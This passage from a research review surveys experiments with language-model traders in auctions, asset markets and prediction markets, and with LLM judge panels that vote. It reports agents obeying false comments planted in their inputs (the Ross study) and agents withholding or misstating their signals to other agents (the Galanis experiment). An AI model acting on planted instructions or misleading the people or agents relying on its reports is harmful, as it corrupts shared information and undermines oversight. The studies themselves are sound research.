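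They accept that a longer round might have produced more trades, but reply that speed matters because a market that converges slowly is inefficient until it converges. That is a fair point about markets with deadlines, but the designers chose both the 300-turn cap and the one-cent minimum step. A ten-cent minimum would have cut the 160 turns in the example to 16. The cap also explains GPT-5.4's results better than Gemini's. Gemini's traders crossed wide spreads, yet trades in their market still fell from 5.4 in the first round to 3.3 in the fourth.

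An earlier replication suggests that the closing rule matters. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, Jia and Yuan (2024) ran Smith's market with 22 sessions of ChatGPT-4.0. Each trading period ended only after three reminders to all traders brought no new prices. This older model completed six trades in four of the five periods and five in the other, and average prices stayed between $2.02 and $2.20.

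Jia and Yuan nevertheless concluded that the models failed to reach equilibrium, because their "coefficient of convergence" went up and down instead of falling steadily. Smith's coefficient of that name measures how scattered individual prices are. Jia and Yuan's appears to measure only how far the average price was from $2.00, in cents, so the two can't be compared. They also report only one session, which makes it hard to tell a trend from noise.

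The double auctions of Erdogan and colleagues provide better evidence that bargaining itself prevents trades, because they had no time limit. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price at the same time. The software matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A matched pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

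When the agents knew only how the others ranked by value or cost, Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.7 each realised 97% of the possible gains, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 realised about 95%. When they also knew everyone's exact values and costs, the figures fell to 78% for Gemini, 62% for Grok and 64% for Claude. For Grok and Claude, the matching still paired buyers and sellers who could have realised more than 99% of the gains. The trades failed because the sellers asked for more and the buyers offered less. For example, a seller with a cost of 30 who knows that the buyer would pay 90 may ask for 80, while the buyer, who knows the seller's cost, bids 40. They do not trade, and they lose a gain of 60.

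Gemini 3.1 Pro can trade very efficiently under some rules. The information it has about the other traders and the number of chances it gets to bid seem to matter as much as its capability.

### When traders have to guess what others will pay

In all these auctions, buyers kept what they bought. Buyers who can resell may sensibly pay more than a good is worth if somebody else will pay even more later, so they have to judge the other traders as well as the good.

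Williams, Suchanek and Smith (1988), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, studied this problem with human traders. The traders exchanged an asset for 15 or 30 periods, and at the end of each period every holder received the same random dividend per unit. They all knew the dividend probabilities, so they could calculate the asset's fundamental value, which is the average total of its remaining dividends. In 14 of the 22 experiments, the price still rose above this value in a bubble and then crashed. Porter and Smith, in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, reported that only experience the traders had gained as a group had been found to bring trading to fundamental value.

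These traders knew the value of what they were buying, unlike the companies bidding for an oil lease. A bubble can form even when everyone knows the common value, because nobody knows what the others will do.

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each period, a share paid 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, an average of 0.7, and cash earned 5% interest. The experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end. Since 14 in cash also earned 0.7 per period, a share was always worth 14.

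Henning and colleagues ran three markets per model, each with 20 copies of that model. The root-mean-square error of the price, a measure of its typical distance from the share's value of 14, was about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 for GPT-4o. The worst model, GPT-3.5, had an error of about 5. The average price across 19 human markets had an error of about 21. They concluded that language models mostly price assets as textbook theory predicts.

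That conclusion did not hold up well in a very similar market. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 models over 20 periods with the same dividends, interest rate and final payment of 14. The prompt stated that the share was always worth exactly 14. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 kept the price almost exactly at 14. The older Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini missed by more than 10 on the same measure. GPT-4o missed by about 5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about 4, roughly six times their errors in the earlier experiment.

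The two studies used different prompts and different numbers of periods, and neither shows which difference mattered. A model's record in one market is evidently a poor predictor of how it will trade in another, even if the asset is the same.

Ouyang and Sui also had the agents write down their plans, and used another model to score the text. When the price was above 14, the agents wrote more about following the trend and about selling to later buyers at a higher price. The plans may not reveal what produced the trades, but prompts that encouraged every agent to chase trends did make bubbles larger, and prompts that discouraged it made them smaller.

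### Mixing models does not reliably help

On factual questions, a group of different models can have a smaller error than its average member, because the models' biases partly cancel. In asset markets, the effect of mixing models is much less predictable. Two of the three mixed markets that Henning and colleagues ran stayed near fundamental value, but the third produced a bubble, though smaller than people typically produce. When Ouyang and Sui put two models in the same market, the mispricing was often between the levels each model produced alone, but in some pairings it was about as bad as with the worse model alone.

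A much simpler market shows how a sensible minority can be drawn into a bubble. In the experiments of Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, six agents forecast an asset's price for 50 periods. They placed no orders. The software set the price from their forecasts of the next period's price:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{average forecast} + 3}{1.05}$$

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everybody forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60, which is the fundamental value. If everybody forecasts 200, the price is about 193. Whenever the average forecast is above 60, the price is lower than that forecast, so a bubble can grow only if the agents keep raising their forecasts.

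The agents earned more the closer their forecasts were to the actual price, and nothing if they missed by more than 7. If five agents keep forecasting 90 and the sixth keeps forecasting 60, the price stays at about 84. The five earn a little, and the sixth earns nothing even though the asset is worth 60.

Saxena and colleagues defined a bubble as a price that stayed above 300 for at least three periods. In groups of six copies of the same model, four of the 15 models tested always produced a bubble, one did in 40% of its runs, and ten never did. Human groups had produced bubbles in five of six earlier experiments. Gemini 3 Flash always forecast exactly 60, and GPT-5 mini's forecasts stayed very close to 60.

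The researchers then put six different models in one market. Only two of the six had produced bubbles on their own, but about half of the 50 runs had a bubble, some after a long quiet period. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, which had not produced bubbles on their own, must have changed their forecasts, because prices went higher than they could have if those two had kept forecasting 60.

Saxena and colleagues placed Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini separately among five copies of Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model that reliably produces bubbles. Both started at 60 and then began to follow the trend. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict what the others would forecast. It earned 536 per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents around it, but it made the price swings larger, so the price became a worse guide to value. GPT-5 mini moved more gradually, earned only 320 per period and dampened the swings.

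Traders who all rely on the same source can also go wrong together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which language models traded alongside noise traders, programs that buy and sell random amounts. The models saw a signal of the asset's fair value, which jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As the share of language models rose, the price followed the fair value more closely. With only language models trading, the average gap between the price and the fair value was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

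In a separate test, the researchers gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and subtracted the part of each response explained by the gap between price and fair value. The remainders were correlated across models, more strongly among more capable ones. Averaging such models, however many, could remove only about half of the remaining variance.

Ross and colleagues then had every agent also read eight comments each round, all claiming that the fair-value signal was 25 to 30% too high. With these comments, the price became less accurate as the share of language models rose. When all the traders were language models, the average error was five to seven times the baseline. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price towards fair value, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment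 partly measures how readily they follow instructions planted in their information. Adding more traders could not correct the error, because each new one read the same eight comments.

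## Prediction markets with simple traders and with language models

In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays a fixed sum, say $1, if a stated event occurs. Anyone can read a price of $0.70 as a forecast that the event has a 70% chance of occurring. The market exists to produce this price, which is useful only if trading combines the traders' beliefs and evidence.

### A market maker that pays for corrections

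A double auction needs traders on both sides. If only three people know anything about an event, each may wait a long time for someone to bet against. An automated market maker solves this problem. It is a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it by formula as traders buy and sell. The best-known formula comes from the economist Robin Hanson. His paper *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) combines two older tools: scoring rules, which reward one person for accurate probability estimates, and betting markets, which produce a joint estimate from a group.

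The market maker sells Yes shares, which pay $1 if the event occurs, and No shares, which pay $1 if it does not. Let *q*<sub>Y</sub> and *q*<sub>N</sub> be the numbers sold so far. The program keeps track of a cost function:

$$C = b \ln\left(e^{q_Y/b} + e^{q_N/b}\right)$$

A trader pays the amount by which a purchase raises *C*. The current price of a Yes share is

$$p = \frac{e^{q_Y/b}}{e^{q_Y/b} + e^{q_N/b}}$$

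The operator chooses the liquidity parameter *b*. The larger it is, the more shares it takes to move the price.

Suppose *b* is 100 and nobody has traded yet. Then *C* is 100 ln 2, or about 69, and the price is 0.50. If a trader buys 100 Yes shares, *C* rises to 100 ln(*e* + 1), or about 131. The trader pays the difference, about $62, and the price moves to *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 0.73. If the event occurs, the shares pay $100 and the trader gains about $38. Otherwise the trader loses the $62.

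A trader who thinks the event has an 80% chance should buy more than that. The table shows what this trader can expect from three purchases.

| Buys until the price is | Shares | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 100 | $62 | $18.0 |
| 0.80 | 139 | $92 | $19.3 |
| 0.90 | 220 | $161 | $14.8 |

Each share is worth 80 cents to this trader, who can increase their expected profit by buying until the next share costs 80 cents. A trader who has enough money and wants the highest expected profit from this one trade will therefore move the price to match their own belief. Economists call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

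*A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) gives a simpler expression for the profit. A trader who changes the probability of the outcome that actually happens from *p* to *p*′ earns

$$b \ln\frac{p'}{p}$$

In the example, 100 ln(0.73/0.50) is about 38. The rule pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast and charges anyone who makes it worse. When all the traders' profits are added up, the intermediate prices cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last prices. With two outcomes and an opening price of 0.50, the operator can lose at most *b* ln 2, or about $69.

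The operator should expect to lose money. Ostrovsky (2012) points out in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* that rational traders would not trade at all without some source of profit. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on markets for combined bets, shows that if the closing prices are the right probabilities, the operator's expected loss is *b* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the closing and opening prices. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a move from 0.50 to 0.80, the expected loss is $19.3, the same as the trader's expected profit in the table. The operator is in effect buying information. Companies including Ford, Chevron and General Electric have used such markets internally, and AI safety researchers have borrowed the idea of market making for overseeing AI systems.

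### Traders who never change their minds

A strictly proper rule gives each trader a reason to bet honestly, but the last price may still be a poor summary of what the traders believe. Suppose one trader believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes 20%. Both have plenty of money, and neither learns from the other's trades. The first moves the price to 0.80 and the second moves it to 0.20, so the forecast depends on who trades last.

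Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied this problem in *When Do Markets with Simple Agents Fail?* (2010), using traders who have fixed beliefs and budgets and make whatever trade looks best at the moment. They showed that the order in which such traders arrive can move the price almost anywhere. For example, the price stays near 0.35 if an optimist trades whenever it is lower and a pessimist trades whenever it is higher, each with a small budget.

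When traders arrive in random order, the price settles where it equals the share of traders whose belief exceeds it. The formulas above show why. A dollar spent on Yes shares raises the price by about (1 − *p*)/*b*, and a dollar spent on No shares lowers it by about *p*/*b*. If a share *s* of the traders have beliefs above the price, and all spend the same small amount, the average movement per dollar is

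$$\frac{s(1-p) - (1-s)p}{b} = \frac{s-p}{b}$$

The price drifts up when it is below *s* and down when it is above.

Suppose 70% of the traders believe the probability of Yes is 0.8 and 30% believe it is 0.2. At any price between those two beliefs, 70% want to buy Yes, so the price settles around 0.70, which is higher than the average belief of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

The economist Charles Manski had already derived this formula for a market without a market maker, in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006). If 70 optimists and 30 pessimists spend a dollar each, the optimists can buy 100 Yes shares at 70 cents and the pessimists can buy 100 No shares at 30 cents. The numbers of Yes and No shares are equal, and the $100 the traders spend covers the payout to the winners.

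Such a price depends on how many traders are on each side of it, regardless of how far their beliefs are from it. If the optimists raised their belief from 0.80 to 0.99, the average belief would rise to 0.75 but the price would stay at 0.70. A price of 0.70 is compatible with an average belief anywhere between 0.49 and 0.91. The average is near 0.49 if 70% of the traders are barely above the price and the rest think the event impossible, and near 0.91 if 70% are certain it will happen and the rest are just below the price.

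Manski's result depends on traders staking their whole budget however slightly they disagree with the price. The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that more cautious traders, who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, stake more the further the price is from their belief. If they are all equally rich, the price then equals the average belief. In the example, at a price of 0.62, each optimist's belief differs from the price by 0.18 and each pessimist's by 0.42, and the two sides balance because 70 × 0.18 = 30 × 0.42. So nobody can interpret a price without knowing how traders choose their stakes. Under either assumption, traders with more money have more influence on the price, which matters if some are very wealthy or act together.

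Othman and Sandholm applied their analysis to what they regarded as a real failure, the 1996 Iowa Electronic Market, where people bet small sums on the US presidential election. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Iowa market matched traders with one another in a double auction instead of using an automated market maker, and human traders can revise their beliefs when they see the price.

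The language models in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* were almost as simple as Othman and Sandholm's traders. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, traded through Hanson's market maker on questions with one right and one wrong answer. Each agent saw the price, then gave an answer and its confidence in it. If its confidence exceeded that answer's price, it spent a fraction of its money equal to the difference. Every agent traded three times per question.

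The market favoured the right answer on 67.6% of the questions, while a single agent got 70.2% right. The market figure has a margin of error of about five points, so trading probably did no harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Markets with 5, 20 or 40 agents did no better. The copies made so many of the same mistakes that ten of them were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

### What a bid reveals

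Traders could do much better if they treated each trade as evidence of what somebody else knows. The students in Plott and Sunder's eleven markets did this in two of the three series. A security's payout depended on which of three states, x, y or z, was true. If the true state was x, about half the traders privately learned "not y" and the others learned "not z". No trader knew the state, but any two with different clues could have identified it by sharing them.

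The table shows the payments, in the experiment's currency, to two types of trader in the first market of the series that failed. The last two columns show the payment a trader would expect from the security after seeing only one clue, given that the three states had probabilities of 35%, 20% and 45%.

| Trader | Pays in x | Pays in y | Pays in z | Expected after "not y" | Expected after "not z" |
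|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 70 | 160 | 300 | 199 | 103 |
| Type II | 230 | 90 | 60 | 134 | 179 |

Suppose the state is x. If everyone knew this, type II traders would buy all the securities at a price of 230. If traders relied only on their own clues, the highest bidders would be the type I traders who had seen "not y", and they would pay up to 199 for a security that pays them 70.

To avoid that mistake, they would have to learn from other people's bids. But a bid of 170 could come from a type I trader who has seen "not y" or from a type II trader who has seen "not z". Those are opposite clues, and no trader knew what the security paid anyone else.

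A separate security for each state removes this ambiguity. A trader who has seen "not y" knows that the y security is worthless to everybody and will sell it at any price above zero. The other traders can then infer from a low price for y that y has been ruled out, whatever the seller's type. Identical preferences also remove the ambiguity, because different bids can then reflect only different clues. However, Corgnet and colleagues tried to replicate these successes and found them fragile.

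### When pooled knowledge never reaches the price

Even perfectly rational traders can fail to pool what they know. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, two people each see a different coin, and a contract pays $1 if the coins match. Whichever side each person sees, they estimate a 50% chance of a match, so neither has a reason to trade if the price is 50 cents. Together they have enough information to know whether the coins match, but they could honestly announce their estimates forever without learning the answer.

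Ostrovsky uses an example with this structure to introduce a condition called separability. A contract is non-separable if, under some set of shared beliefs, every trader's estimate is the same number whatever that trader has seen, even though the contract's value is still uncertain. If this can't happen, the contract is separable. Then, whatever the price, as long as the value is still uncertain, some trader's private information may give them a reason to buy or sell.

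Separability can also be tested with something like a vote. A contract passes if, for every possible price, each trader can be given points based only on what that trader has seen, so that the total is positive whenever the contract is worth more than the price and negative whenever it is worth less. For a contract that pays if both coins are heads, giving +1 point for heads and −2 for tails works at any price between 0 and 1, because two heads total +2, one head totals −1 and two tails total −4.

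No such points exist for the contract on matching coins. Let the first trader contribute *a*<sub>H</sub> or *a*<sub>T</sub> points and the second *b*<sub>H</sub> or *b*<sub>T</sub>. The totals would have to satisfy

$$a_H + b_H > 0, \quad a_T + b_T > 0, \quad a_H + b_T < 0, \quad a_T + b_H < 0$$

Adding the first two inequalities makes the sum of all four numbers positive, while adding the last two makes the same sum negative.

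Ostrovsky proved that if a contract is separable, its price converges to its true value in every equilibrium as trading continues. This holds for any opening price and any shared beliefs about which states are likely. It also holds when traders think ahead, although convergence may take longer because a trader who will trade again can sometimes gain by hiding information at first.

The proof uses a hypothetical outsider who watches every trade and knows the traders' strategies. The outsider's beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while the contract's value was still uncertain, then by separability at least one trader could expect to profit by moving the price, and this opportunity would return round after round without shrinking. A trader who kept ignoring it would not be maximising profit, so the traders' strategies could not be an equilibrium.

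If a contract is non-separable, some shared beliefs will leave the market stuck, but others may not. Suppose the first coin lands heads 60% of the time. The person who sees the second coin will estimate the chance of a match at 60% if it shows heads and 40% if it shows tails. The resulting trade reveals the second coin to the person who has seen the first.

The main weakness of the theorem on separable contracts is that it assumes ideal traders. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed that markets for such contracts can fail to pool information when some traders have imprecise beliefs about the probabilities and dislike that uncertainty. The opening price can then influence the result, and their experiment confirmed both effects. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) add that a small change in the traders' private information can make a separable contract non-separable, so a market designer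 would need to know quite precisely what the traders know.

### Three agents and three signals

Galanis's experiment with three trading agents tested whether language models behave like the traders in Ostrovsky's theorem. The agents traded on whether a company's profits would exceed a million, which depended on three yes-or-no signals about its sales in different countries, each with a 50% chance of being Yes. Every agent knew how the signals determined the answer and what kind of information the others had. All the contracts were separable, so the price should always have reached the correct answer.

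The agents traded in a fixed order through Hanson's market maker, with *b* equal to 100. Each agent started with £1,000, and the prompt listed how far various trades would move the price, so the agents did not have to calculate this themselves. The first wave, in January 2026, used eight models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba in twelve teams, four of which mixed models. Galanis ran 1,772 markets at four levels of difficulty.

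| Level | The answer is Yes if | Each agent sees | Actual signals | Ideal price after each of the three trades | Median probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two signals are Yes | its own signal | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | almost 1 |
| Medium | all three are Yes | its own signal | Yes, Yes, No | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | almost 1 |
| Hard | all three are Yes | its own signal | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.73 |
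| Very hard | exactly two are Yes | the other two signals | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

The ideal prices assume that all the agents reason perfectly, consider only their current trade and know this about one another. At the easy level, the first agent sees a Yes. The answer is then Yes if at least one of the other two signals is also Yes, which has a 75% chance, so the agent moves the price to 0.75. It would have moved the price to 0.25 if it had seen a No, so the second agent can infer that the first signal is Yes. The second agent's own signal is also Yes, so it moves the price to 1.

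The good results at the medium level are weaker evidence that agents can learn from prices, because the third agent sees a No, which settles the answer whatever the others have done. At the hard level, the third agent sees a Yes and has to infer both of the other signals from the earlier prices.

Some markets also did very badly, which the medians don't show. Galanis measured accuracy by log error, the negative logarithm of the probability that the final price implied for the correct answer. It is 0 for a perfect price and 0.69 for a price of 0.50, and Galanis capped it at about 34.5. The median was 0.09 but the mean was 5.2, because the final prices in some markets implied almost no chance of the correct answer. At the very hard level, 30% of markets ended with a price within 0.1 of the wrong answer.

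The agents' losses support the same conclusion. The market maker pays traders for improving the forecast, so perfect traders would have earned an average of £25 each, but the agents lost an average of £46 each. Models that scored higher on a general index of capability did better, mainly because their teams had fewer disastrous markets. Their typical market was no more accurate than that of lower-scoring models.

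### Learning from a price that does not move

At the very hard level, each agent sees that the other two signals are Yes. If its own hidden signal is No, exactly two signals are Yes and the answer is Yes. If its own signal is also Yes, all three are Yes and the answer is No. Every agent therefore starts with an estimate of 50%.

Ideal traders would still find the answer, as follows:

1. The first agent sees the second and third signals. If both were No, at most one signal could be Yes, so the agent would know that the answer was No and move the price to 0. It sets the price at 0.50 instead. Everyone can now infer that at least one of those two signals is Yes.
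2. The second agent sees the first and third signals. Suppose the third were No. From the first agent's trade, the second agent would know that its own signal must be Yes. It would then know all three signals and move the price to 1 or 0. It leaves the price at 0.50, so the third signal must be Yes.
3. The third agent, which can't see the third signal, works this out. It already knows that the other two are Yes, so there are three, and it moves the price to 0.

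The third agent has to learn from a price that stayed the same. To do this, it must work out what the second agent would have done if the third signal had been No, which depends on what the second agent inferred from the first. At the easy level, an agent only had to work out what one other agent had seen.

This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle in which people with dirty faces can see everyone's face except their own. The models described the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked them about it in a separate session, but none of the agents appeared to recognise it in the market.

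People have similar trouble with this kind of reasoning. Galanis cites earlier experiments in which most people managed no more than two steps. In one, 93% of people acted rationally, but only 22% showed the fourth level of reasoning about other people's rationality.

The market's failure is striking because the agents' information is easy to combine in other ways. Galanis's proof that the contract is separable uses a simple set of points. An agent contributes −1 point if it sees two Yes signals, +4 if it sees one and −10 if it sees none. The possible totals are these:

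| Number of Yes signals | Total points | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | No |
| 2 | 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 + 4 − 10 = −2 | No |
| 0 | −10 − 10 − 10 = −30 | No |

If the agents reported honestly, a program that added up these points would always get the answer right, and no agent would have to think about the others. But the program's designer would need to know in advance how the signals determine the answer.

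### Talk, time, strategy and feedback

Half of the markets allowed agents to post public comments. If every agent had honestly stated what it had seen, the answer would have been clear immediately, but comments had no significant effect on accuracy. Ostrovsky's theory predicts that comments make no difference, because prices reach the correct answer without them. That can't explain the result at the very hard level, where prices usually did not reach the correct answer and honest comments would have helped.

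The agents did hold back information. Their private notes averaged about 84 words and their public comments 40. Galanis used Gemini 3 Flash to classify each comment as revealing, withholding or misstating the agent's signal. Agents withheld or misstated their signals more often at the harder levels, where the others most needed the information.

Giving agents three turns each instead of one made no significant difference either, and neither did telling them to maximise their profit over the whole market instead of the current round. The agents seem to have been poor at planning ahead. They revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible lengths of a market, even when they knew the market would run for nine rounds. An agent loses nothing by revealing its signal after its last trade, but the first and second agents revealed hardly more at that point. The third agent always traded in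 rounds 3, 6 and 9, so the pattern may partly reflect its place in the trading order.

On average, the opening price had no detectable effect. But at the very hard level, the worst markets ended up further from the truth when they started closer to it.

Galanis also tested feedback by running another 1,728 markets in which agents first read a summary of the first wave. Accuracy did not improve, and the agents shared less in public and misled one another more often. This was a weak test of whether agents can learn from experience. The summary included, for instance, the findings that complex markets were less accurate and that the third trader earned the most, but it did not explain how to infer a signal from a price. It also listed the finding that public comments had no effect on accuracy, which gave agents little reason to be open.

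### Stronger models and a price of 0.50

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models brought the price within 0.1 of the truth more often than the four most capable teams from January did at the easy level (81% versus 66%), the medium level (100% versus 87%) and the hard level (51% versus 44%), but not at the very hard level.

| Final price at the very hard level | January, all teams | January, four most capable teams | April |
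|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of the correct answer | 19% | 22% | 17% |
| Within 0.1 of 0.50 | 38% | 56% | 66% |
| Within 0.1 of the wrong answer | 30% | 9% | 10% |
| Anywhere else | 13% | 13% | 7% |

The stronger models made fewer confident mistakes but no more correct forecasts. Galanis calls this failure benign for a trader but unhelpful for people who want to learn from the price. Those people can't tell whether the agents jointly hold the answer or know nothing. Developers have released stronger models since April, which may do better.

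Galanis interprets the prices near 0.50 as a sign that the models struggle to reason about one another. There is another possible explanation, which the experiment does not rule out: an agent may follow the reasoning but doubt that the others have. Suppose the third agent believes that the second reasons correctly with probability *r* and otherwise leaves the price at 0.50 whatever it sees. If the third signal is Yes, the price will stay at 0.50 for certain. If it is No, the price will stay there with probability 1 − *r*. Since the two cases were equally likely to begin with, the third agent should now estimate the chance that the signal is No, and so that the answer is Yes, at

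$$\frac{1-r}{2-r}$$

If the second agent always reasons correctly, the right price is 0, which is also the ideal price. If it reasons correctly half the time, the right price is 0.33. If it does so less than a third of the time, the right price is between 0.40 and 0.50, which Galanis would count as hedging. Only about one in six of the April markets at this level came close to the truth, so an agent that doubted its teammates this much might well have been right.

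## Panels of language models that vote

Voting is simpler for agents than trading, because each agent only has to give its own answer and doesn't have to work out from a price what the others have seen. Developers use voting panels of language models to check facts, review code and grade other models' answers. The main obstacle is shared error, since Condorcet's jury theorem guarantees a reliable majority only if the voters err independently.

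### How many votes a panel is worth

Score each voter 1 on the questions it gets wrong and 0 on the rest. The error correlation *r* between two voters is the correlation between their scores. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions. Suppose every pair in a panel of *n* equally accurate voters has the same *r*, and let *v* be the variance of one voter's score. The share of the panel that is wrong then has variance

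$$\frac{v}{n}\left(1 + (n-1)r\right)$$

For independent voters, the bracket equals 1 and the variance is *v*/*n*. The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters that would give the same variance as the correlated panel:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula from survey sampling to nine language models acting as judges. On one task their average *r* was 0.44, so they counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number of votes approaches 1/*r*, or about 2.3, as *n* grows.

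The effective number describes how much the vote share fluctuates, not how often the majority is right. The earlier panel of 101 members, who tend to get the same misleading questions wrong, has an *r* of about 0.34 and an effective number of about 2.9. Three independent voters as accurate as its members would reach a correct majority about 88% of the time, but the panel's majority is correct only about 80% of the time. The effective number is useful for comparing panels, but predicting a panel's accuracy requires a fuller model of how its errors arise.

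### The error left in an infinitely large panel

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, used a model that analysts of credit risk apply to loans that default together. On each question, every agent gets a hidden score:

$$\text{score}_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

All agents share *W*, and each agent has its own ε<sub>i</sub>. Both follow a standard normal distribution. An agent is right if its hidden score falls below a cut-off, set so that this happens with probability *p*. The latent correlation ρ is the correlation between two agents' hidden scores.

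In a very large panel, the individual parts average out and only *W* matters. Whenever *W* is high enough to give each agent less than an even chance of being right, the majority is wrong. The probability of that is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. For agents that are right 80% of the time, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.8) is about 0.84. With a latent correlation of 0.6, dividing by √0.6 gives about 1.09, and Φ(−1.09) is about 14%. One agent is wrong 20% of the time, so even an infinite number of agents would remove less than a third of the errors.

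Latent correlation is the correlation between agents' hidden scores, while *r* is the correlation between their right and wrong answers. Whether an answer is right depends only on which side of the cut-off its score falls. Two agents with similar scores can land on different sides, so *r* is lower than the latent correlation. How much lower depends on accuracy. A latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.37 for agents that are right 80% of the time, and about 0.27 for agents that are right 95% of the time. The formula for the effective number of votes uses *r*, not the latent correlation.

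The next table is for agents that are right 80% of the time. Li and Hai measured the latent correlation between pairs of models from different families. It was below about 0.24 for 5% of pairs and above about 0.85 for another 5%.

| Latent correlation | *r* | Most effective votes possible | Error of an infinitely large majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no limit | 0% |
| 0.24 | 0.13 | 7.8 | 4% |
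| 0.60 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 14% |
| 0.85 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 18% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

A better way of counting the votes would not remove the remaining error. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) derived the same limit for the best possible voting rule, assuming that every pair of models is equally correlated.

### Measuring how often models err together

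To see where real models fall in this table, Li and Hai had 28 of them approve or reject 1,557 items. Twenty were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 0.5 and 35 billion parameters. The other eight were larger models that the researchers reached online, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. There were four tasks:

- deciding whether a piece of evidence supported a claim
- checking worked solutions to mathematics problems, half of which contained a planted arithmetic error
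- reviewing short programs, some with a bug that made them fail a test
- telling true answers from common misconceptions

Each model voted four times on each item, which made 174,384 votes. The models answered in one word, without reasoning first.

Asking the same model again produced almost no new information. The median latent correlation between repeated votes by one model was 1.00, and taking the majority of three such votes barely changed the result. Between open-weight models from different families, the correlation averaged 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that deserved rejection. The eight larger models' votes seem to have been even more correlated. On items that deserved rejection, the estimates were 0.78 for misconceptions, from only ten pairs of models, and 0.90 for fact-checking, from only three. The method cannot estimate a correlation for a model that approves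 or rejects nearly everything, as many of the small models did on mathematics and code.

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing models from different developers makes their errors less correlated, so knowing who developed them is evidently a poor substitute for measuring the errors. After adjusting for accuracy and task, Li and Hai found no clear difference in error correlation between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. Kohli found only a small difference, and each of the three most correlated pairs in that panel combined models from different developers. On medical questions, however, Turkmen and colleagues estimated latent correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 across families.

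Reasoning before voting had mixed effects too. When eleven of the open-weight models reasoned first, their latent correlation on items that deserved rejection fell by 0.17 to 0.36 on three tasks. The change on mathematics was too uncertain to interpret. The eight larger models showed no clear change.

Larger panels helped a little. Li and Hai measured a panel's loss by combining its wrong approvals with its wrong rejections. Going from 3 models to 25 reduced the loss by about a fifth on fact-checking, and by a little over a tenth on code review and misconceptions. On mathematics, where many small models were close to guessing, the loss rose slightly.

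### How many approvals to require

A simple majority treats both kinds of mistake alike, but approving a dangerous program may be much worse than rejecting a sound one. A panel can allow for this by changing the number of approvals it requires. Li and Hai define the loss as

$$\text{loss} = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{good}) + \kappa\, P(\text{approve} \mid \text{bad})$$

The weight κ is the ratio of bad to good items multiplied by how many times as harmful a wrong approval is as a wrong rejection. If half the items are bad and a wrong approval is four times as harmful, κ is 4.

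Suppose five independent judges each approve 80% of good items and 25% of bad ones.

| Approvals required | Good items rejected | Bad items approved | Loss if κ = 1 | Loss if κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8% | 10.4% | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 26.3% | 1.6% | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 67.2% | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.68 |

With five judges, requiring three approvals is best when κ is 1, but requiring four is better when κ is 4. Strict rules protect less when the judges' votes are correlated. If all five always voted alike, requiring five approvals would still let through 25% of the bad items.

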